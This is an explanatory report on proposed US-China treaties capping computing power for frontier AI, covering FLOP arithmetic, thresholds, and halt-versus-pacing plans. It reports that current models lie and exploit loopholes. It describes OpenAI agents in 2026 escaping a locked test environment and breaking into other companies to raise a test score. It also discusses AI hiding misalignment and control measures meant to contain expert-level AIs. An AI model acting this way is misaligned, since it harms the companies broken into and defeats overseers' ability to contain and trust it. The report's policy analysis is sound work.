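# Proposed US-China Limits on Computing Power for Frontier AI: Design, Verification and Enforcement

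## Computing power, AI chips and the idea of a cap

A US-China agreement to cap computing power for AI would set a limit on the computation used in both countries to train the most capable AI models and, in some versions, to run them. Research groups and individual authors have drafted several versions since 2023, but neither government has adopted one. The two governments' actual agreements on AI are much narrower. In September 2026 they agreed to open a dialogue about AI, as The Indian Express reported in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

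### What a cap would count

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the network gives useful output. This takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Because the totals are so large, they are written as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

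FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip or data center can compute, while FLOP measures the total amount of computation. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centers, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits of memory. Since data centers hold many types of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

Developers use computing power for an AI model in three stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, images or sound and learns to predict what comes next. Text is split into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. In post-training, developers train the network further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference is the running of the trained model to produce output for users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing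 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, that post-training typically takes much less computing power than pretraining. A treaty would still have to state whether post-training counts toward a cap.

Two formulas give the size of a training run, and both come up again and again in the design of a cap. One works from the model:

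Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or another 4 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula is a rule of thumb. For networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

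The other formula works from the hardware:

Training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its advertised speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s together deliver 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 50% they would need about 23 days, and at 30% about 39 (own arithmetic, using an advertised speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per H100).

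Outsiders can use this method to estimate training compute from little information. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained an image model for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", meaning days of work by one older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimated the total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, using that figure, the chip's data sheet and an assumed utilization of 30%. Because the two formulas use different facts, each provides a check on the other. The number of parameters and tokens a laboratory declares also implies, within a factor of about two, how much chip time the training took.

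The choice of unit also distinguishes two kinds of limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such agreements might work in practice, notes that a threshold can be set in FLOP or in FLOP/s. A training cap is set in FLOP and limits the total computation used to train one model, however long the training takes. A capacity cap limits the chips, FLOP/s or electrical power that a site, company or country may have. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a month, 10,000 of them three days, and 100 of them most of a year. A training cap treats these three cases the same, but a capacity cap could allow the smallest cluster and prohibit the largest.

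Inference, or running a trained model, needs only the forward part of the calculation, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and training that model took as much computation as 30 billion such answers (own arithmetic). A popular service can generate that many, which is why inference takes up most AI computing power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that 90% of its workload was inference.

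### Why computing power and not something else

A developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a treaty could in principle limit any of these. Treaty designers chose chips partly because computing power strongly affects what a model can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves that show a model's prediction errors shrinking as parameters, data and computation grow. Developers have acted on these findings, and the computing power behind AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending, according to Epoch AI. However, the curves predict average error on the training task and are much less reliable for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

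The practical argument is about control. Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can take one back after publication. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip is in one place, and while one person uses its capacity nobody else can. Its owner can shut a user out, crudely, by pulling the plug. Inspectors can count chips and read their speed off a data sheet, whereas no agreed unit exists for the skill of a researcher, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control one. Large groups of chips are also hard to overlook: 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before any cooling. Finally, very few firms can make the chips at all. The ratings that Sastry and colleagues gave to each ingredient show how far computing power stands apart:

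| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Can its holder exclude others? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can anyone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The survey qualifies these judgments. A satellite image of a data center does not show what its chips are computing, and training spread over many sites would be harder to detect.

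*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also points out that a developer can work out a training run's FLOP before starting it, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Tests of a model's capabilities can't be run until there is a model to test. Sastry and colleagues argue for acting on development as well as use because, once a model exists, a copy runs on few enough chips that an authority would struggle to find it, and thieves or the developer may spread copies widely. Some harms also depend little on how widely a model is used. One user with one copy could obtain the design of a pathogen and pass it on.

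### Only a proxy

FLOP are a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm it might cause, and both links are weak in places. The California report lists several weaknesses. Models for text, images and other kinds of data use vastly different amounts of computing power. A FLOP count does not measure how widely a model spreads through the economy. Better algorithms keep lowering the number of FLOP needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. The report concludes that regulators should not rely on training computation alone. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further and calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds shortsighted.

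Inference also complicates a cap, because a model can do better without more training if it spends longer on a problem or tries it many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computation while running. A gap that large would matter a great deal for a cap set at 10^24. The paper also compares existing legal thresholds and finds that all of them count training and none attaches a duty to inference.

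*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends training compute as a proxy, while calling it indirect. It argues that aviation regulators can draw on a long record of known failures, but AI regulators have no such record. Tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. A crude measure that anyone can check in advance may therefore be more useful than a finer one that comes late and misses some dangers. This seems right, and it supports FLOP as a first trigger, but it does not show that any particular number is safe. Of the proxy's two main weaknesses, better algorithms are easier to deal with than extra computation at inference. The parties can lower the cap as algorithms improve, provided they agree on each reduction. Lowering a training cap does much less about inference, because that computation happens after the count has stopped.

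### From an essay to draft treaties

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made an early public call for a cap in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (also circulated as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*), published in TIME on 29 March. Others had just proposed a six-month pause on training the largest models, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. The essay asked governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and to lower the cap over the years as training became more efficient, but it did not propose a specific figure.

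In autumn 2023, Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, proposed a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, around the size of ChatGPT. The proposal appeared in *Taking control* (2023), a set of recommendations for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), followed within weeks and set two thresholds. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, civilian or military, and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, for instance through outside audits and risk assessments. The lower threshold is low enough that a single H100 at 40% utilization would reach it in 29 days (own arithmetic). Regardless of the computing power used, the draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in most or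 all domains.

The text describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them. An international agency, which the parties would still have to create, could lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that it knew how to build such systems safely. Some of the drafting is out of date, because the treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers while large developers now train mostly at 16 bits or fewer. The treaty has no rule for converting one into the other. Verification is a larger gap, since states would report their own large concentrations of chips and the treaty leaves almost everything about checking those reports to later negotiation.

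Governments adopted the unit in the same period, but used it to trigger regulatory duties rather than to set a ceiling. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties.

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty was open to every state, gave no special role to the United States or China, and left verification for later. Work in 2025 took up verification and gave the two countries a larger role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP but puts a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of it. By July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten could compare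 eight proposals that included detailed measures for verification or enforcement. Discussion in 2026 has also turned to "pacing", which means slowing AI development rather than halting it.

### A shared cap is not an export control

The United States already limits China's access to computing power, but its purpose is to keep China behind, not to move toward a cap. Since October 2022 it has barred the sale to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI, along with much of the equipment for making them. The rules have changed since then, and Trump has been open to selling China some fairly advanced chips, as NDTV reported in *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes the effect as a limit on China's ability to train the most advanced models independently.

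The United States can impose export controls on China without its consent. Under these controls, China makes no commitments or declarations and admits no inspectors, and American companies can train models of any size. A shared cap would bind both countries, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Most of the design work concerns how to provide that proof.

Export controls and a shared cap can still affect each other. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of one-sided throttling to bring about mutual throttling. On this view, export controls are leverage for a deal. Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, say they speed up China's drive to make its own chips. Others reply that China was working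 toward this well before 2022. If the critics are even partly right, the controls are undermining a shared cap, which would depend on only a few firms being able to make the chips.

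## Deciding what the caps are for

The purpose of the cap determines what each government would have to prove. Suppose a company wants to build a data center with 100,000 AI chips. Under a halt on AI progress, the company could run existing models there but not train large ones, and inspectors would need a way to distinguish running models from training them. Under a plan for slow, supervised progress, the company could build the data center as long as both governments could see what goes on in it. A fixed ceiling would require the company to get a license and keep each training run below a certain size. If the worry is only about AI systems that build better AI systems, the relevant measure is how much of the data center the company reserves for its own research.

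Proposals exist for all four aims, and they share the premise that superintelligence may be only years away. The blogger thezvi accepts that premise in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* but grants that anyone who rejects it should oppose such plans.

### A halt that could last decades

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, want nobody to build superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. They released their draft treaty in November 2025.

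Scher and colleagues start from the fact that engineers cannot read a model's goals from its parameters or write new goals into them. They think alignment, the task of making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend, is far from solved. They point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. They expect harder versions of the problem to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power, so Scher and colleagues consider 10% more than enough reason to stop.

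The limit has to come early because nobody can predict how large a training run must be before a dangerous ability appears. Both countries also have to adopt it. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also end before anyone has solved the problem, whereas governments can end a longer halt early.

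A long halt requires the draft's most contested provision, a ban on some research. Algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) has cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. If that continued for ten years, a job that now takes 100,000 chips would fit on two (own arithmetic, since 3^10 is about 59,000), too few for inspectors to find. The draft therefore prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence or would undermine verification, though it calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

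People could keep using existing models, training small ones and developing specialized AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have misuse under control. A globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. They understandably leave the details open, so a party that stood to gain from the halt could keep judging the record too short.

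The proposal concedes that an agreement this demanding may not last for decades. It also lists the drawbacks if the agreement does last: useful AI left unbuilt, the loss of the American lead, losses for industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and new state powers that a government could abuse. On the risk of abuse, it argues that the current race is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

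### Paced growth under joint supervision

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a forecast of an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a year-by-year story of what it thinks governments should do instead. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

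Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives a detailed summary. In 2029 the two countries agree to declare their chips, and for about a year they pause all new training while they install devices that can verify the pause. Existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
- They make almost all AI research public, while customers' use of the models stays private.
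- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single project gets far ahead.
- Governments steer progress toward larger computers and away from better algorithms, which are harder to control.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains that both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In 2035 they stop at AI that equals the best human experts in every field, and vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. Since the AIs may not be trustworthy, the plan relies on "control", which means guarded data centers, monitoring by AIs from rival companies and constant attempts by testers to break the defenses. The work takes until 2040 in the plan's scenario, but the pause can continue indefinitely if more time is needed, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the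 ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group behind the plan.

The best argument for the plan is that safety research needs labor as well as time, and the plan would provide much more of both. Hamamoto reproduces estimates by Eli Lifland, a co-author, comparing Plan A with a near-full-speed race. The period between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world would last about six years under Plan A and about one year in the race. Plan A would yield a million researcher-years of safety work, including work done by AIs, against 200 in the race. That is six times as much time and 5,000 times as much work (own arithmetic from Lifland's figures). Kokotajlo says in the interview that a decade of purely human research would probably not be enough, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might finish in a few years.

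Supporters also say that people would give up little. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and in the story the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that growth that fast is realistic. Supporters need it to claim that a slowdown would feel like a boom, but they can argue for pacing over racing without it.

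A more serious difficulty is that regulators in several countries have to judge repeatedly, over years, whether the next model is safe to build. One bad judgment at the top of the range could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, acknowledge this risk. Lifland's median estimate of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A is 72%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

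### A ceiling with licensing beneath it

Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft treaty combined a ban above one threshold with regulation below it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, builds a longer plan around the same structure. For at least 20 years, states would prohibit superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in. Companies would need licenses for large training runs and data centers. International institutions would then take over enforcement, and scientists would work toward a theory of intelligence good enough to predict what a system can do before anyone builds it.

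In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, expanded March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre argues that most of what people want from AI requires only one or two of these. A medical model, for example, can be highly intelligent without being able to run a company. Aguirre would therefore cap the computation used for training and the speed at which a model runs, make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and encourage powerful AI tools below the cap.

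Such a ceiling is appealing because it is simple and leaves most of the industry alone. A company knows in advance whether its next model is legal, and the regime may barely affect companies that never train at the frontier. Developers near the ceiling could stop racing, since none of them could get ahead by using more compute.

A fixed cap, though, would allow more capable models as training methods improve. If methods keep improving threefold a year, then after five years a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start (own arithmetic). To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the cap regularly or restrict research, and restricting research would bring them most of the way to MIRI's halt. Aguirre's distinction has another problem, because a FLOP count cannot show whether a developer has made a tool or an autonomous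 agent.

### A narrow limit on automated AI research

The fourth aim is to limit AI systems that design and improve AI systems, while leaving most AI development alone. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons to treat this as a separate danger. AI agents inside a company could plant malicious software in its systems and scale up harmful abilities on its servers. Progress could also become so fast that governments notice new threats, for instance in weapons or hacking, too late to respond.

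In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

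The AI Futures Project suggested some concrete rules a week later. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, pacing means controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. Hamamoto lists the options:

- a temporary pause on more capable models, including those a company uses only internally
- a minimum share of computing power for customers, say 70%, and for openly conducted safety work, say 25%
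- a rule that only older models may automate research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce

Of the four aims, this one would burden the public least, since people would keep every existing AI service and might even get cheaper ones. It also acts directly on the feedback loop that could turn years of progress into months. Preparing such measures early could prevent cruder ones. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* warns that a backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centers.

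The same report criticizes "pacing" as a vague term that could cover many policies, and notes that slower progress could delay medical cures and economic growth. The vagueness also matters for verification, because a chip performs the same arithmetic whether a person or an AI designed the experiment. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to look at how a laboratory organizes its work. A limit on research's share of computing power is easier to check, but its effect fades as the laboratory's total computing power grows. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading laboratories spend around half their computing power on AI research and that a cut to about 10% would slow the race significantly. If a laboratory's total grew 4.4-fold a year, the long-run rate for training runs, the computing power used for research would return to its old absolute level about 13 months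 after such a cut (own arithmetic).

The table compares the proposals. It lists the two ceilings separately because they differ in length and in what would end them.

| Proposal | What it caps | For how long | What it permits | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Existing models, small training runs, specialized AI | A long record of success in alignment, expert agreement, controls on misuse |
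| Plan A | Capability, under a ceiling that both countries raise together | About ten years in the story | Public research, private use of models, new data centers under inspection | High confidence that AI systems are trustworthy |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, self-improving AI and large training runs | At least 20 years | AI below the ceiling, with licenses for larger projects | A science that can predict what a system will be able to do |
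| Aguirre's ceiling | Computation in training and speed in use | No fixed date | AI tools below the cap | An international decision to lift the cap |
| Narrow limit | Automated AI research | Undecided | Services to customers, safety research, other uses of AI | Undecided |

### Halting or pacing

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want time for alignment research, but they disagree about how to use it. Plan A argues that an early halt would waste much of that time. Researchers would be studying weak systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones, just as safety work on the neural networks of 2010 would have helped little with today's chatbots. They would also lack strong AI to help them.

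The same reasoning supports having more chips. Some ways of building AI are safer but less efficient. For example, a model that reasons in readable text is easier to monitor than one that reasons in numbers nobody can interpret. In a race, a developer that chose the safer method would fall behind. Under a verified agreement, all developers could choose it and use extra computing power to make up the lost performance.

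One of the authors puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-run, ten-year Plan A, 50% under an equally long slowdown that relies on blunt computing caps, and 20% with no slowdown. On these guesses, the quality of the slowdown matters more than having one at all. Lifland's estimate for Plan A is only 42%, below the other author's figure for blunt caps, but it covers bad versions of the plan as well as good ones. The two estimates are therefore not directly comparable, though much of Plan A's advantage seems to depend on carrying it out well.

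Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the alignment work. The first AIs able to do research may not be good enough to solve the problem, more capable ones are more dangerous to create, and either kind may be neither aligned nor controllable. Kokotajlo's interview supports their doubts. He says that a misaligned AI that understands its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. If nobody can tell which results to trust, a million researcher-years are worth much less.

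Plan A has the better argument about how long a deal would last. Alexander points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before lapsing in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a halt would have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and about a 12% chance of lasting 30 (own arithmetic). The risk might fall as the rule became a habit, and a halt gives the parties fewer new decisions to quarrel over than a ceiling that keeps rising. But a plan that brings benefits only after several decades needs an unusually durable treaty, and a halt leaves less safety research behind if the treaty fails early.

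The growth in chips is harder to defend. Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, and the story reaches 60 billion in 2034, about 200 times as many. A party that hid 1% of the total would have 2.8 million in 2029 and 600 million in 2034, more than twice the 2029 world total (own arithmetic). Verification would have to improve enormously just to keep hidden capacity constant. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power, which is why the plan includes arrangements for destroying the new data centers. MIRI's draft also lets existing chips survive, and it acknowledges that this could allow a short breakout time, the time a country would need to build what the agreement prohibits after openly abandoning it.

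Pacing looks better than a halt if supervision is excellent, but it loses more if supervision is mediocre. Plan A comes close to saying this. Hamamoto reports that Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown, allows that one might be better than its own proposal, and grants that well-meaning regulators would find a shutdown harder to botch. The two approaches begin in much the same way, with governments counting chips and stopping large training runs while existing models keep running. Washington and Beijing could take those steps before choosing between the approaches, although MIRI's restrictions on research could not wait for long.

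### How the models of 2026 change the choice

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Altman later said that the world may have to pace AI development.

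The escape supports MIRI's view of the danger but complicates its case for a halt. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments must act before dangerous models exist. They warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research simply by running, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive checks. The July agents caused no catastrophe, but they did their damage while running, and a cap on new training would have left them in place. Supporters of a halt therefore need to address limits on inference now.

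Plan A has problems with both control and timing. Its long pause depends on keeping expert-level AIs inside guarded data centers, and in July much weaker systems got out of an environment that OpenAI had locked. One possible reply is that OpenAI was racing, whereas under Plan A rival companies would spend years attacking one another's defenses. That is a fair reply, but nobody has tried such an arrangement. The timing may be the bigger worry. Plan A's scenario puts the deal in 2029, while Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. His group has responded by suggesting that the United States start with domestic rules and later expand them into an international agreement.

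A ceiling is now easier to explain because it can refer to a known event. The journalist Garrison Lovely wants the United States to ban training runs larger than those behind the escaped models and to seek a verified agreement with China, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). That limit would still permit new models trained with as much computing power as the ones that escaped. *A Narrow Path* would have prohibited such models, so its supporters would now have to ask governments to withdraw existing systems as well as block future ones.

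The narrow limit has gained the most support in 2026, including from people whose work it would restrict, but there may also be the least time to put it in place. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. As AI takes over more of a laboratory's ordinary work, it becomes harder to say which part of that work a limit should cover.

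## Setting the cap on training

A training cap needs a numerical limit and a rule for what counts toward it. Published proposals set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range comes partly from disagreement about danger and partly from differences in what the proposals count.

### The proposed numbers

Most proposals have two thresholds. Nobody may train a model above the strict threshold. Above the lower, monitored threshold, a developer needs approval or a license, or at least has to register the run. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals they compared give figures. They say *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above 10^25, but that paper mentions the figure only as an example of a first ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. They also say Aguirre's plan would require a license above its lower threshold,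 but under the plan developers would report and register those runs.

| Proposal | Strict threshold | Monitored threshold | What the monitored threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | None fixed | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Closer scrutiny |
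| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | A license |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting and registration |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall the downloaded copies, so MIRI's separate limit for existing models would forbid large improvements to them. For new models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its code, data and planned FLOP before training, and could use only training methods on an approved list.

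The next table converts the thresholds into hardware (own arithmetic, with 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 and 40% utilization).

| Training FLOP | H100-days | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 290 | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 | 2,900 | 7 hours |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 8 years |

Such conversions depend heavily on their assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. They assume 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Under the table's assumptions, the same computation takes 18 days.

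MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so one of 10^27 would cost around a billion (our calculation). A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out models that were good but not the best in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons step by step, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24.

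No system had used 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre proposed the higher ceiling, but the largest training runs may now exceed it. Leading companies rarely publish their totals, so outsiders can't be sure which run is the largest. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a MIRI analysis from December 2025, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early that year, used about 2 × 10^26. If the largest runs have kept growing 4.4-fold a year since its release, they are now near 3 × 10^27 (own arithmetic). In that case, even the most permissive of these ceilings would force the leading companies to scale back.

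### The argument over 10^24

MIRI explains why scaling laws can't show how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can carry out AI research by itself. Scaling laws predict a model's average error, not its abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, when both have been improving fast. MIRI therefore admits that the parties would be betting that 10^24 FLOP, its proposed cap, is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

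MIRI responds to this uncertainty by proposing a cap well below the frontier. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, when a sensible driver would brake hard. Existing models also seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also expected an agreement to take effect only after a year or two, by which time 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model.

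Earlier arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. Their draft would also let a technical body authorize training runs above the cap for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

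Critics of the 10^24 FLOP cap can cite MIRI's own statement that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A cap far below those models gives up useful technology, and MIRI agrees that too low a threshold would waste a huge amount of value. A commenter on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the EU's threshold is ten times higher and that California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26 FLOP. Governments that impose only safety duties at those levels may not take a ban at 10^24 seriously. The commenter suspected, though, that the official thresholds reflected political feasibility rather than an analysis of safety.

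Another commenter questioned whether a very low cap could be enforced. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, one H100 at full speed could do it in about a day. No authority could enforce a limit that low, so the plan would have to rely on something else. MIRI accepts the milder point that inspectors would notice a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips far more easily than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it gave this little weight in choosing its cap.

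The critics are right that nothing ties danger to 10^24 in particular, but they have no evidence that a higher number is safe, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 make it harder to call frontier models harmless. The choice depends mostly on which mistake a government would rather make. A cap that is too low rules out useful models, but the parties can raise it later, whereas they may not get the chance to lower a cap that is too high.

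### What counts toward the cap

Two developers can do the same work and report very different totals, so the parties have to agree on which computations to count and how. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning, and large searches in which a developer trains many versions to find the best settings. Writing a better prompt doesn't count, because it doesn't change the parameters. For different number formats, they count the raw operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's total.

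A treaty should specify whether the computation used to generate trial answers in reinforcement learning counts toward the training cap. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of trial answers, and its developer trains it on the best tenth of them. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10^22 (own arithmetic, with 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training). If only the training counts, the developer stays below MIRI's limit of 10^23 for existing models, but if generation counts too, the total is 2.6 times the limit. The definition includes the whole process of reinforcement learning, which suggests that generation counts.

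Synthetic data, or training material written by an AI model, raises a similar question. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can then reach a given level of ability with far less computation than it would need from scratch. If the teacher took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the student takes another 5 × 10^23, the student's total under MIRI's definition is 5 × 10^23, which is legal with approval.

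Aguirre would also count the teacher model's training. This method counts every computation that could have affected the model's final output, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI model supplied some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The student's total would then be at least 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP covers even more, because it applies to all the computation behind any single output, including running the model.

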